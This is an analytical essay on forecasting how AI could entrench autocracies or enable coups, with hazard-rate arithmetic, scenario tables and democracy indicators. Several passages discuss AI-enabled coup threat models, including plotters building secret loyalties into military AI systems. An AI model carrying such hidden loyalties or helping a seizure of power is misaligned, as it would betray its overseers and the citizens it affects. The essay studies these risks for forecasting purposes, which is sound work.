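Governments funded by oil already depend less on taxing their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares them with future governments funded by AI taxes, and warns that both have little incentive to look after their people. It states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich by world standards and spend heavily on their citizens. These two monarchies are a better warning about entrenchment, because a government can keep people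 comfortable without giving them a way to remove it.

Von Knebel cites evidence that oil-based economies are more likely to slide back into autocracy, but does not discuss resource-rich countries that stayed democratic. Including two of these countries changes what the evidence suggests.

| Country | Before the resource wealth | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Norway (oil) | Established democracy | Remained a democracy |
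| Botswana (diamonds) | Newly independent, with multiparty elections | Kept holding elections; the ruling party lost in 2024 |
| Venezuela (oil) | Dictatorship | Democracy from 1958, until elected leaders dismantled it after 1998 |
| Saudi Arabia (oil) | Monarchy | Remained a monarchy |

Norway, Botswana and Saudi Arabia fit the idea that resource wealth tends to strengthen whatever institutions a country already has. Venezuela doesn't, because it became a democracy and later stopped being one, while depending on oil throughout. Four hand-picked cases can't establish a rule either way. If AI revenue did tend to strengthen existing institutions, it would do more to keep autocracies from becoming democratic than to bring down strong democracies.

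Full automation would make governments less dependent on people than oil ever has. Norway's government still needs people to staff its hospitals, pay income tax and serve in its army. The Gulf monarchies come closer to not needing their citizens' labour, but they rely on millions of foreign workers instead. No country has run without human workers, so we can only use theory to predict what would happen if one did.

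Citizens who lost their economic importance could still vote, and their votes would count as much as before if the government respected the result. Bargaining power matters most when a government refuses to leave office, because a general strike can then make the country ungovernable. Losing that power might therefore affect democratic recovery first. In Nord and Lindberg's figures, democracy returned after 54 percent of breakdowns, and that share could fall even if breakdowns became no more common.

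### AI that helps citizens and courts

AI could also make elected officials easier to check. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones. Ordinary internet search produced about the same gains, so the result is reassuring about AI's accuracy but doesn't suggest that voters will become much better informed. Study volunteers may also look things up more carefully than they would at home.

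A program called Rosie, which activists in Brazil built in 2016, is a better example of new power for citizens. It searches legislators' expense claims for suspicious items and publishes what it finds. Volunteers could not easily have read all those claims. But Rosie depends on data the government publishes, and a government that wanted to avoid scrutiny could stop publishing it.

Another possible benefit is easier participation. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (2025) argues that AI could bring more people into politics by explaining policies and helping them deal with officials. In some countries, citizens can force a national vote by collecting signatures. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, expects AI to make this cheaper by drafting proposals and finding supporters. Such votes can release public anger before it becomes dangerous, but a well-funded group could use the same tools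 to fake a popular movement and win a vote before anyone has properly debated the proposal.

Competition between AI companies would help with many of these problems. Citizens could compare answers from rival systems, and a government could not control what everyone reads by putting pressure on one firm. Page treats competition and transparency as necessary for AI to benefit democracy. But Forethought expects competition to push companies and armies to automate quickly, with less time to check for misplaced loyalties.

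Courts and legislatures could use AI to keep up with a faster executive. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest studying government systems that automatically obey court orders or report abuses to Congress, as well as tools that help judges and whistleblowers. These are still mostly research questions, while government departments are already using AI. The executive can also adopt AI more easily, because a president can order an agency to buy a system, while members of Congress have to agree with one another first.

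## Putting an AI effect into the forecast

Any estimate of AI's effect on a regime's survival is partly a judgement. A forecaster can still state that judgement separately from the arithmetic, so that others can see which assumption produces the answer.

### Converting the one measured effect

Frantz and colleagues linked one more unit of digital repression to a 1.3-percentage-point drop in the yearly risk of collapse, which is the only estimate to convert. Subtracting that from the average hazard of 3.8 percent leaves 2.5 percent, a hazard ratio of 0.66. The chance of collapse within 20 years then falls from 54 to 40 percent.

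This is a forecast about AI only if digital repression caused the difference, which Frantz and colleagues don't claim. They found a near-zero result within regimes, but this is weak evidence against an effect because many regimes' scores barely changed between 2000 and 2017.

The conversion also assumes that adopting AI has the same effect as a one-unit rise in the index. The average autocracy scored 0.79 and the average democracy −0.51, so one unit is about three-quarters of the gap between them. The effect might be much smaller if a government only adds facial recognition to existing cameras, and larger if it replaces riot police with machines, though the index doesn't cover that second use.

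For a regime with a different base rate, the forecaster has to choose between subtracting 1.3 points and multiplying by 0.66. A monarchy with a 2 percent hazard would fall to 0.7 percent by subtraction and 1.3 percent by multiplication. A military regime with a 13 percent hazard would fall to 11.7 percent by subtraction and 8.6 percent by multiplication. The study doesn't show which method is right. Multiplying is safer, since subtraction would give a negative hazard to any regime that starts below 1.3 percent.

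### Weighting scenarios

Someone who finds the 40 percent figure possible but doubtful can average it with other possibilities. The weights in this table are illustrative.

| Effect of AI | Weight | Hazard ratio | Yearly hazard | Collapse within 20 years | Still in power after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1 | 3.8% | 54% | 2.1% |
| Surveillance helps the regime | 25% | 0.66 | 2.5% | 40% | 7.9% |
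| The ruler needs far fewer people | 10% | 0.25 | 0.95% | 17% | 38% |
| AI makes the regime easier to topple | 5% | 1.5 | 5.7% | 69% | 0.3% |
| Weighted average | | | | 47.5% | 7.1% |

The 20-year forecast falls modestly, from 54 percent to about 47 percent. The 100-year forecast more than triples, from 2.1 to 7.1 percent, and over half of the 7.1 comes from the scenario weighted at only 10 percent.

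This happens because small differences in the yearly hazard compound. After a century, almost every regime in the "none" scenario has fallen, so most of the survivors come from whichever scenario has the lowest hazard, even if that scenario was unlikely. It also has the least evidence, since no ruler in the data could replace most of his soldiers and police with machines. The immune fraction causes the same problem.

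Doubling the weight on that scenario to 20 percent, taking the extra 10 points from "none", lowers the 20-year chance of collapse from 47.5 to 44 percent and raises the 100-year chance of survival from 7.1 to 10.7 percent. Two forecasters who disagree about automated armies can therefore make fairly similar forecasts for 2046 but very different ones for 2126.

Averaging the hazard ratios first, which gives 0.865, and running the model once understates long-run survival. Over 20 years the answer is nearly the same, at 49 percent. Over 100 years survival comes out at 3.5 percent, half the correct figure, because the average treats a small chance of a very durable regime as a certain but slight increase in durability.

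### Checking a scenario against the ways regimes fall

A single hazard ratio can conceal implausible assumptions, so it helps to calculate it from separate ratios for each way of losing power. These ratios are also invented, and describe an autocracy where AI hampers protesters and opposition parties but makes one security chief dangerously powerful.

| How the regime falls | Yearly risk now (points) | Hazard ratio with AI | Yearly risk with AI (points) |
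|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Election | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Coup | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Everything else | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Total | 3.8 | 0.85 | 3.23 |

The overall ratio is only 0.85. To reach 0.66 through protests and elections alone, AI would have to remove more than 70 percent of the risk from both.

The ratio of 0.25 is even harder to justify. If AI ended every successful protest, coup and election defeat, the remaining 1.7 points would give a ratio of 0.45. To reach 0.25, AI would also have to prevent almost half of the other endings, a mixed group that includes rebellions and regime changes from within the elite. Automated forces might do that, but a forecaster who doubts it and uses 0.45 would cut the weighted chance of lasting a century from 7.1 to 5 percent.

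The effect also takes time to arrive. If *r* is the eventual hazard ratio and *a* is the share of the effect that has arrived by a given year, that year's ratio is 1 − a(1 − r). With an eventual ratio of 0.66, the chance of collapse within 20 years is 40 percent if the whole effect arrives at once, 43 percent if it arrives in equal steps over ten years, and 47 percent if it arrives in equal steps over 20 years.

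Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives reasons for expecting either a short or a long delay between the invention of very capable AI and its widespread use. AI could shorten the delay by connecting itself to an organisation's systems and planning the staff's training. Regulation could make it much longer. In an autocracy the ruler decides the regulations, so they would probably delay the adoption of AI less in the police than in hospitals, though officials who dislike being watched can still delay it.

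### Events with no precedent

For an AI-enabled coup there is no base rate to multiply. The usual substitute is a chain of conditional probabilities, which splits the event into steps and asks how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened. For a coup in a particular democracy between 2027 and the end of 2040, a forecaster might write:

1. AI can replace most of the soldiers and officials a coup needs: 50 percent.
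2. If so, one person or small group controls enough of it: 30 percent.
3. If so, they try to seize power: 20 percent.
4. If they try, they succeed: 50 percent.

Multiplying these invented numbers gives 1.5 percent. In an average democracy, where the risk of breakdown is 1.4 percent a year, that would raise the chance of breakdown over those 14 years from about 18 to 19 percent. In a rich, old democracy, where the best guess was 0.1 percent a year, it would roughly double the 14-year chance, from 1.4 to 2.9 percent.

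Chains look more rigorous than they are. Even the estimate for the first step depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. When the same researchers were asked about all human occupations, the date was 2116. The change in wording moved the date by nearly 70 years. Both dates may be too late, because the survey predates much recent progress.

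A worse problem is that the steps often share causes. Suppose each of four steps has a 20 percent chance if safeguards are strong and an 80 percent chance if they are weak, and a forecaster thinks the two cases are equally likely. Each step then has a 50 percent chance on average, and multiplying four of those gives 6 percent. The correct answer is about 21 percent, because the whole chain has a 41 percent chance if safeguards are weak. The forecaster should therefore calculate the chain's probability separately for each case and then average the results.

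Adding steps can also make the final probability too low. Eight steps at 80 percent each give 17 percent overall, while eight at 90 percent give 43 percent, and few people can tell an 80 percent chance from a 90 percent one. Late steps often deserve very high probabilities, since most of the obstacles have gone by then. For example, a leader who has already arranged for the army's machines to obey him alone is much more likely to attempt a coup than the average leader.

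A chain also covers only one route. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, faced this problem when he estimated the risk for the United States in *46* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP. He put the risk at 10 percent, with no deadline, and called the figure "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some extra influence. He suggested about a 40 percent chance that someone would take a flagrant step, such as building secret loyalties into the AI, and about 40 percent that the plan would then work.

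Multiplying two steps at 40 percent each gives 16 percent. Davidson's lower answer of 10 percent could reflect the earlier steps, which were likely but not certain. He then wondered whether his answer should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the president, and perhaps the two probabilities should be added. If each route had a 16 percent chance, adding them would give 32 percent. The chance of at least one coup would be 29 percent if the routes were independent, and lower still if both depended on the same things, such as whether superintelligent AI arrives at all.

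The probability of his last step could also reasonably be much higher or lower than 40 percent. Davidson points out that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only a tenth of the military's AI systems, if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. But he expects an automated army to consist of hundreds of specialised systems, with contractors and security staff looking for sabotage. A company might find it very hard to corrupt enough of those systems.

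### Published estimates

Davidson's 10 percent is one person's judgement. The most useful group forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) in May and June 2026. The survey asked how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The answer will be determined by the Economist Intelligence Unit's (EIU) Democracy Index, which currently classes China and Russia as authoritarian. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected little change.

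The experts were more pessimistic about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, the median expert gave roughly a 25 percent chance that at least four of the ten would be authoritarian, and a 5 percent chance that at least five would be.

If the two countries that are authoritarian today stay that way and the other eight have equal and independent risks, a 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight become authoritarian implies about a 12 percent chance for each by 2040, or 0.9 percent a year. That is nine times the best guess for rich, old democracies, though one of the eight, India, is not rich. Becoming authoritarian on the EIU's scale is also a steep fall. The EIU has a separate category for hybrid regimes, which has included Türkiye, so a country can become an electoral autocracy on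 V-Dem's scale without becoming authoritarian on the EIU's.

If each of the eight countries had the same 12 percent chance of falling, independently of the others, the chance that three or more fall would be about 6 percent, close to the experts' 5 percent. So the experts seem to have treated the countries as independent. If AI is a common cause, the countries should tend to fall together, and the chance of three or more should be higher for the same chance of two. The answers also don't isolate AI's effect, because a world with rapid AI progress may differ in other ways, such as a more intense rivalry between the United States and China.

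Other published numbers concern different events. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from "power centralization" by 2030 above 10 percent, even if governments and companies take sensible, affordable precautions. However, the category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe could mean $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks they considered at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm without such precautions. These estimates are evidence that experts are worried, but they can't serve as the probability of a coup.

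The economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 percent risk of perpetual totalitarianism within the next 1,000 years. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports the figure but considers the true risk much lower. If Caplan's risk were spread evenly, it would be about 0.005 percent a year, or 0.1 percent over 20 years. Anyone who thinks AI is the main danger would instead put most of the risk in the next few decades.

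One of will_aldred's (2024) Metaculus questions has a 6 percent forecast that a single AI company will dominate the world economy five years after artificial general intelligence arrives. A company could dominate the economy without seizing political power, and a coup could succeed even if no company dominated the economy.

Betting markets need an extra correction at such low probabilities. A comment on *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* explains why an event with a 1 percent chance might stay priced at 5 percent. A trader who bets against it ties up 95 cents for perhaps four years to earn 5 cents, a return of just over 1 percent a year. Safe savings often pay more, so nobody corrects the price. Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, so they don't have this problem, but they also lose less by answering carelessly.

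### How long the data would take to show an effect

Data on regime collapse will eventually replace some of this guesswork, but slowly. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they plan a trial, and many use a formula that the statistician David Schoenfeld published in 1983:

D = (z₁ + z₂)² / [p(1 − p) · (log HR)²]

D is the number of collapses needed, HR is the hazard ratio, log is the natural logarithm, and p is the share of regimes that have the AI system. The usual value of z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect.

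If half of regimes have AI and AI halves their hazard, D is 7.85 / (0.25 × 0.48), or about 65. Autocracies collapsed 41 times between 2001 and 2017, about 2.4 times a year, so 65 collapses would take 27 years, or longer if AI is preventing some of them.

| Hazard ratio | Share of regimes with AI | Collapses needed | Years at the 2001–2017 pace | Years if AI makes collapses rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
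| 0.5 | Half | 65 | 27 | 36 |
| 0.66 | Half | 180 | 75 | 91 |
| 0.25 | Half | 16 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.5 | One in ten | 180 | 75 | 79 |

Medical trials can look for much smaller effects because they can recruit more patients. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* uses the formula to plan a heart-failure trial. With an expected hazard ratio of about 0.85, the trial needs 1,156 deaths or hospital admissions. Frantz and colleagues count only about 240 collapses of autocracies since 1946.

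The symbol p is easy to misread. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations*, a guide from a Cambridge research unit, labels it an "event rate". A forecaster who took that label literally and entered 0.038 would conclude that detecting a halved hazard requires about 450 collapses instead of 65.

The table assumes that regimes with AI are otherwise similar to those without it. *Sodium channel-inhibiting drugs and cancer survival*, the plan for a study of patient records, cites Schoenfeld's warning that the calculation may be unreliable when treatment is not assigned at random and the groups differ greatly. The warning applies here because governments choose whether to buy AI. Groups of unequal size also increase the number of events needed. In the same plan, detecting a hazard ratio of 1.42 requires 1,344 deaths with 20 untreated patients for each treated one, compared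 with about 255 if the groups were equal.

An effect on a single exit route takes even longer to detect. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* adapts the formula to cases where patients can die of several causes, which requires specifying what share of failures will come from the cause of interest. To detect a halved risk of falling to protest, all 65 events must be protest-driven collapses. Those make up 23 percent of the total, so collecting 65 would take almost 120 years at the recent pace.

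The formula also shows whether Frantz and colleagues had enough collapses to detect an effect. Because their index is a continuous score, its variance replaces p(1 − p). *Sample-size calculations for the Cox proportional hazards regression model with nonbinary covariates* (2000) derives this version and an adjustment for other variables in the model. The index has a standard deviation of 0.82 and a correlation of 0.42 with the government's technical capacity, so detecting a hazard ratio of 0.66 per unit would take about 82 collapses, twice as many as they had. With 41, they would have missed a real effect of that size about half the time, even before allowing for the other variables, so their lack of a clear result is weak evidence that the effect is zero.

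The large effect that dominates the 100-year forecast should be the easiest to detect once it exists. If half of autocracies had a hazard ratio of 0.25, researchers could probably detect it in about 11 years. But if only five of about 63 regimes had automated forces at first, detecting the effect would take around 56 collapses, or 25 years, and by then the technology would probably have changed again.

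### Can the past say anything about advanced AI?

Every regime in the records depended on human soldiers, officials and informers. Someone who expects AI to replace these people can fairly object that a hazard estimated from 2001–2017 data applies to a kind of government that will no longer exist.

The objection holds for the size of AI's effect. No survival model can estimate the benefit of an automated army from years when nobody had one, and a narrow confidence interval around such an estimate would be misleading. The ratio of 0.25 therefore has to come from an argument about how rulers use force.

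A forecast of AI's effect still needs the base rate, because an effect is a difference from what would otherwise have happened. At the historical rate, a given autocracy has a 2 percent chance of lasting 100 years. For that chance to be 50 percent, the yearly hazard would have to fall to about 0.7 percent, a hazard ratio of 0.18. Someone who rejects all historical data and calls the outcome fifty-fifty may seem neutral, but the estimate implies that AI, or something else, will remove more than four-fifths of the risk, which may be true but needs an argument.

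A ruler with automated police would still face some of the old risks, such as losing a war or dying without an accepted heir. The novelty of AI doesn't by itself favour rulers over their opponents, so it justifies a wider range of hazard ratios on both sides of 1. A forecaster who widens only the side that favours rulers should defend a specific argument for doing so, such as the claim that machines will obey orders that soldiers would refuse.

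The past deserves more weight in near-term forecasts than in distant ones. Most autocracies will probably still rely on human police in 2030, but nobody can be very confident that they will in 2080. The main disagreement is therefore whether, and how soon, machines could take over the use of force from people. Someone who is fairly sure that machines will do this within a few years might put 50 percent on the ratio of 0.25 and only 20 percent on no effect. The chance of collapse within 20 years would then be 33 percent, and the chance of lasting a century would be 22 percent, three times the chance under the original weights.

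## Choosing indicators to track

Regime collapses may be too rare to reveal an effect of AI for decades, so a forecaster also needs indicators, which are measurable signs that tend to change before the outcome does. For example, a forecaster can check whether machines are replacing soldiers and police without waiting for regimes to fall.

### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator changes early, comes out on a regular schedule and is hard to fake. Tunisia shows how an indicator can be faked. After President Kais Saïed seized extra powers in 2021, he held elections that most parties boycotted and that, according to Nord and colleagues, served to legitimize his rule. The return of elections still raised Tunisia's score on the Electoral Democracy Index, and V-Dem for a time listed the country as democratizing.

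The sign also has to be much more common before the event than at other times. Suppose a democracy has a 2 percent chance of breaking down in the next two years, and a sign appears before 60 percent of breakdowns and in 10 percent of the democracies that survive. Of 1,000 such democracies, 20 will break down, and 12 of those will show the sign. Of the 980 that survive, 98 will show it too. So 110 democracies will show the sign, and about 11 percent of them will break down.

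The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the sign = odds before × (share of breakdown cases with the sign ÷ share of other cases with it)

In this example, the odds are 2/98 × 6, or 12/98, which again gives a probability of 11 percent. The risk has risen more than fivefold, but nearly nine in ten countries with the sign will keep their democracy. If the sign is absent, the risk falls to about 0.9 percent. A sign that appears before 90 percent of breakdowns but also in 80 percent of other cases raises the risk only from 2 to 2.2 percent.

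A second sign that also appears in 60 percent of countries heading for breakdown and 10 percent of the rest would raise the risk from 11 to 42 percent if the two signs were independent, but they rarely are. Suppose that, among countries that already show the first sign, the second appears in 90 percent of those heading for breakdown and 60 percent of the rest. The risk then rises only to about 16 percent. *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (Wike, 2026) describes how several democracy indices fell for the United States in 2025. Those indices reflected many of the same events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent warnings.

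The hardest number to find is usually how often a sign appears in countries where democracy did not decline, because researchers tend to study the countries where it did. The political scientist van Lit points out that studies of how institutions prevent autocratization rarely compare countries where it happened with countries where it didn't. He proposes matching each declining country with a real one that had almost the same institutions and did not decline.

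### Political indicators

| Indicator | Source and frequency | False alarms to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature's power to constrain the executive | V-Dem, yearly; Bright Line Watch, a few times a year, for the United States | A popular president whose party holds a large majority |
| Courts' power to constrain the executive | Same as above | A new government replacing judges whom an autocratic predecessor installed |
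| Media censorship | V-Dem, yearly | Wartime limits; pressure on the media that never spreads to courts or elections |
| Repression of civil society | V-Dem, yearly | Legal action against violent groups |
| Changes to term limits | Constitutions, court rulings and news reports, as they happen | Reforms that make limits stricter; failed attempts to remove them |
| Purges of the security forces | News reports and official appointments, as they happen | Ordinary retirements; the removal of officers loyal to a former dictator |

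V-Dem publishes its scores each March for the previous calendar year. If a government begins censoring newspapers in January 2027, the change will not appear until March 2028. News reports are faster, but forecasters who use them have to decide in advance what counts as a purge. Otherwise, they could mistake any general's dismissal for one.

Some of these signs can appear whether or not a leader is entrenching his power. In the Dominican Republic, President Luis Abinader amended the constitution partly to guarantee that power would change hands, so a list of "constitutional changes affecting presidents" would include a reform that protected democracy. A purge may mean that a dictator has become too strong for other officers to restrain, or that he has just discovered a plot and is in danger.

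Media censorship is the most common tactic in V-Dem's latest data. Nord and colleagues find it in 32 of the 44 autocratizing countries (73 percent), and repression of civil society in 30 (68 percent). Neither figure can replace the 60 percent in the example, because both describe countries already in decline. A forecaster would need to know how many of these countries used each tactic a year or two before their decline began, and how many stable countries used it.

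Forecasts can also be circular. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index includes media freedom, so censorship lowers the score that researchers use to identify a decline. Censorship that appears to warn of a decline is therefore partly the decline itself. The index does not include the constraints that courts and legislatures place on the executive, so using those as indicators is a fairer test.

Most of these indicators are also of little use for a closed autocracy. North Korea's legislature, for example, already has no power. In such regimes, purges and preparations for a succession are more informative, along with the AI indicators below.

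Indicators with different schedules and scales can seem to conflict. In July 2026, Bright Line Watch's experts gave American democracy their highest rating of Trump's second term. Two months later, *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (Schmitz, 2026) described an assessment by the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA that put the country's democracy at its lowest level in 50 years of measurement. Both can be right, because the July rating was only a partial recovery. Comparing each indicator with its own past is safer than comparing it with another indicator.

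### No fixed order of decline

If democratic institutions always declined in the same order, a forecaster could tell how far a country had moved away from democracy by seeing which institutions had already declined. Researchers have looked for such an order and disagree about what they found.

*Patterns of democratic backsliding in third-wave democracies* (Wunsch and Blanchard, 2022) covers 79 countries that had a democratic transition after 1974. For each year up to 2020, it classifies the state of three kinds of safeguard: elections, the media and civil society, and the legislature and courts. It then groups countries with similar histories. Thirty-five countries were fairly stable, and the other 44 followed four different patterns of backsliding.

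In Serbia, elections, official checks, and the media and civil society all deteriorated at nearly the same time after 2012, but in a group of eight countries, almost all the damage was to the media and civil society. Attacks on the media and civil society often came first, but the countries that lost both an independent legislature and independent courts were more likely to return fully to autocracy.

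Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, found a different average order in 69 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. Legislatures, courts and other official checks tended to weaken first, followed by the media and civil society, and then elections. The researchers had expected the media and civil society to weaken first. The order varied by country, and the media and civil society did weaken earlier in countries with long experience of democracy.

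Their method may explain some of the disagreement. They compared 31 indicators in pairs, and if one had the lower score for most of a decline, they inferred that it had fallen earlier. But a legislature that was weak from the start would also have a low score throughout, so it would appear to have fallen early even if it never got weaker. Wunsch and Blanchard note that many newer democracies introduced free elections before they built strong courts and legislatures, so this could easily have happened.

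The order also seems to be of little use for predicting how a decline will end. In a later version of the study, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (2025), Sato and colleagues report that the sequence was remarkably similar whether democracy survived or broke down. The 2022 version had suggested one exception, that declines beginning with weaker oversight of the executive, weaker legislative investigations or a less independent election authority typically ended in breakdown. But 62 of the 69 declines ended in breakdown, so knowing that these ones typically did adds little to the base rate, and the seven cases in which democracy survived are too few to establish what they had in common.

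The United States fits the average order that Sato and colleagues found, since its legislature's power fell sharply in 2025 while its election scores held steady, but elections won't necessarily be next. A forecaster should watch all three kinds of safeguard at once and raise the estimated risk most when the damage spreads from one kind to another.

### Indicators of AI's effect

Political indicators can show that a government is becoming harder to remove, but not whether AI is the reason. To determine that, a forecaster needs to track whether AI is weakening a particular check on rulers.

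| Indicator | Check or exit route it concerns | Does anyone measure it today? |
|---|---|---|
| People needed for a given amount of policing or military force | Soldiers and police refusing orders; coups | No. Staff numbers exist, but not the number a government could manage with |
| Share of state revenue from taxes on work | Citizens' bargaining power, including strikes | Partly. Many governments publish tax revenue by type |
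| Who can inspect and instruct the AI that security services use | Courts, legislatures and officials who might block a seizure of power | No. Researchers have studied a few systems |
| How few actors hold the strongest models | Rivals who could resist a coup | Partly. Outsiders can compare released models, but know less about unreleased ones |
| Purchases of surveillance systems | Protest and opposition campaigns | Partly. Some police contracts and exports are public |

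The first indicator matters most for long-range forecasts and is the hardest to measure. A government can keep 100,000 soldiers and police on its payroll long after machines have made most of them unnecessary, so they could lose the power to stop it by refusing orders without any change in the size of the force. It would be more useful to estimate how many people would have to cooperate to clear a capital city or make 1,000 arrests. Military exercises and real crackdowns offer some evidence. In China, police forces that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers, but budget cuts can also shrink a force.

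Tax data are easier to get but need careful interpretation. Income tax on wages and social insurance contributions depend on people working. Sales taxes do too, less directly, because most people pay them out of their wages. If these taxes make up a falling share of government revenue, AI companies could be replacing workers as a source of revenue, or the price of oil could just have gone up.

Researchers could repeat Sania and colleagues' comparison of six systems annually to track control over AI in the security services. The original study compared the systems at ten stages, from the original idea to current use. Its questions include how a government bought the system, whether outside audits are independent, whether the system keeps logs, and whether anyone has overridden its safeguards. An annual survey could also cover whether one official can change the system's instructions alone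 and whether a court can read the logs. The main obstacle is secrecy, because the systems that matter most for a coup may have no public documentation.

The number of companies with strong models is also an incomplete measure. Five companies with similar models are a weaker check on power if all five depend on the same government, or if only a few people inside each can use its best system. Surveillance purchases are an imperfect indicator too, because a government may never learn to use the equipment, or may buy it because it is already in trouble.

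V-Dem's Digital Society Project measures some of this. Its experts rate digital repression, including arrests for online posts, in almost every country each year, with scores going back to 2000. For internet filtering and shutdowns, they rate what a government is able to do separately from what it does. That distinction is useful because successful repression can be hard to see. If people stop criticising the president because they know that software monitors everything they write, arrests for online posts may fall.

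But the project wasn't designed to measure AI, and none of these ratings would show that drones had replaced half the riot police. No regular source seems to track that kind of change.

There are no confirmed cases of AI-enabled entrenchment, so nobody can calculate how often the AI indicators appear before it. Forecasters can still use the indicators to update the weights on different scenarios. The earlier illustrative forecast put 10 percent on a scenario in which the ruler needs far fewer people. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance of seeing a police force run reliably with half its former staff by 2030 if that scenario is right, and a 5 percent chance if it is wrong. Seeing this would raise the scenario's weight from 10 to 53 percent. If the other weights shrank in proportion, the chance of collapse within 20 years would fall from about 47 to 33 percent. Writing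 down both estimates before the evidence arrives makes it harder to adjust them afterwards to fit a preferred conclusion.

### The U.S. Democracy Threat Index

The most developed public system for tracking political indicators in one country is the U.S. Democracy Threat Index, which Metaculus and Bright Line Watch launched in late 2025. It covers 39 events that could happen within a two-year period. Anyone can forecast them, and Metaculus (2025) added a $10,000 prize pool to reward accuracy. The index is the average probability of the events, so a higher number means a greater expected threat.

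Bright Line Watch divides the events into six areas. The forecasts below, one from each area, are for 2027–2028 and date from August 2026.

| Area | Example of an event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator refuse to concede | 27% |
| Political rights | The government tries to revoke a naturalised citizen's citizenship for later conduct | 81% |
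| Civil liberties | The government formally investigates at least five of the top 50 universities | 85% |
| Rule of law | Justice Department leaders override normal procedures to protect the president, his family or his allies | 75% |
| Checks and balances | The president or another official tells law enforcement not to enforce a federal court order | 45% |
| Information and influence | A cabinet agency gives a firm a $100 million benefit after it spends $1 million on a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president | 30% |

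The index for 2027–2028 peaked at 47 percent in November and December 2025 and then settled at 39 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*. The post, written some time after the drop, suggests that forecasters may have been reassured by special elections that went smoothly and by a grand jury's refusal to indict Letitia James, an opponent of Trump. For 2025–2026, 11 of the 37 events still in use (30 percent) had happened by August 2026. That share could still rise, but not fall, before the period ends on 31 December.

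Metaculus also filled in the results for 2021–2022 and 2023–2024 to provide base rates. But two periods are a very small sample. By Laplace's rule, an event that happened in neither would still have a 25 percent chance of happening in the next one. Both periods also fell under the same president, Joe Biden.

A more serious criticism is that the choice of events is partisan. Larks, a commenter on Metaculus's announcement, called Bright Line Watch a group of left-wing academics who had listed things they thought the Trump administration might do. Larks also disputed the index's past result that Biden's Justice Department did not override normal procedures to protect his family, because the department had offered his son a plea deal that Larks considered a favour.

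Metaculus replied that it would reconsider calling Bright Line Watch nonpartisan, but defended the group's record. During Trump's first term, the group's experts rated American democracy less harshly than the public did. Its reports have also criticised Biden and others on the left, and conservative outlets such as Fox cite its work. Metaculus added that the project tests the experts by comparing their forecasts with what happens.

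This is a reasonable defence of the people involved, but it doesn't settle whether their list is balanced. Astral Codex Ten notes that the question about benefits for firms mentions cryptocurrency, a way of buying influence so far associated with Republicans. Even a fair-minded group writing in 2025 would think of the threats in the news that year. The list would then make 2021–2024 look safer than it was, and a later president who abused power in new ways might score well. So the index is a poor way to compare presidents, though it is better for tracking changes within one presidency. The individual forecasts are useful even to someone who thinks the list is biased.

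Changes in forecasts over time also need adjusting, because the chance that something happens before a deadline shrinks as the deadline approaches. If the daily risk stays constant, a 10 percent chance with a year left becomes about 5 percent with six months left. Bright Line Watch corrected for this and found that most of the 2025–2026 forecasts barely changed between January and August 2026. The main exception was a rise in the chance that the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition politician.

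The index is a simple average of the chances of 39 events, so it gives each event the same weight, however serious it is. One event is a senior military leader joining an election campaign too soon after active duty. It counted as having happened when Nancy Lacore, a former head of the Navy Reserve, filed to run for Congress in January 2026. Another is the president suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. If the chance of that suspension rose from 5 to 55 percent, the index would rise by only 1.3 points, and an equal fall in the chance of a minor event would cancel the increase.

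The average also counts an attempt the same as a success. Bright Line Watch's experts expected an investigation of a leading Democrat to lead to charges 79 percent of the time, but to a conviction by 2030 only 7 percent of the time. After correcting for the experts' past pessimism, Bright Line Watch put the chance that at least two losing candidates would refuse to concede in 2026 at 14 percent. If that happened, the experts saw a 27 percent chance that the winner of the first such race would not be sworn in on time. Multiplying the two gives about 4 percent, which is more relevant than the 14 percent to someone worried about entrenchment.

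An average also doesn't show whether the events would happen together. An index of 39 percent implies that the expected number of events is about 15 of the 39. That could mean roughly 15 occur in any plausible future, or that there is a 39 percent chance that all of them occur and a 61 percent chance that none do. The second case would be far more dangerous, because courts and voters can resist a few abuses more easily than dozens at once. A forecaster could check for this by asking how likely it is that 25 or more will occur.

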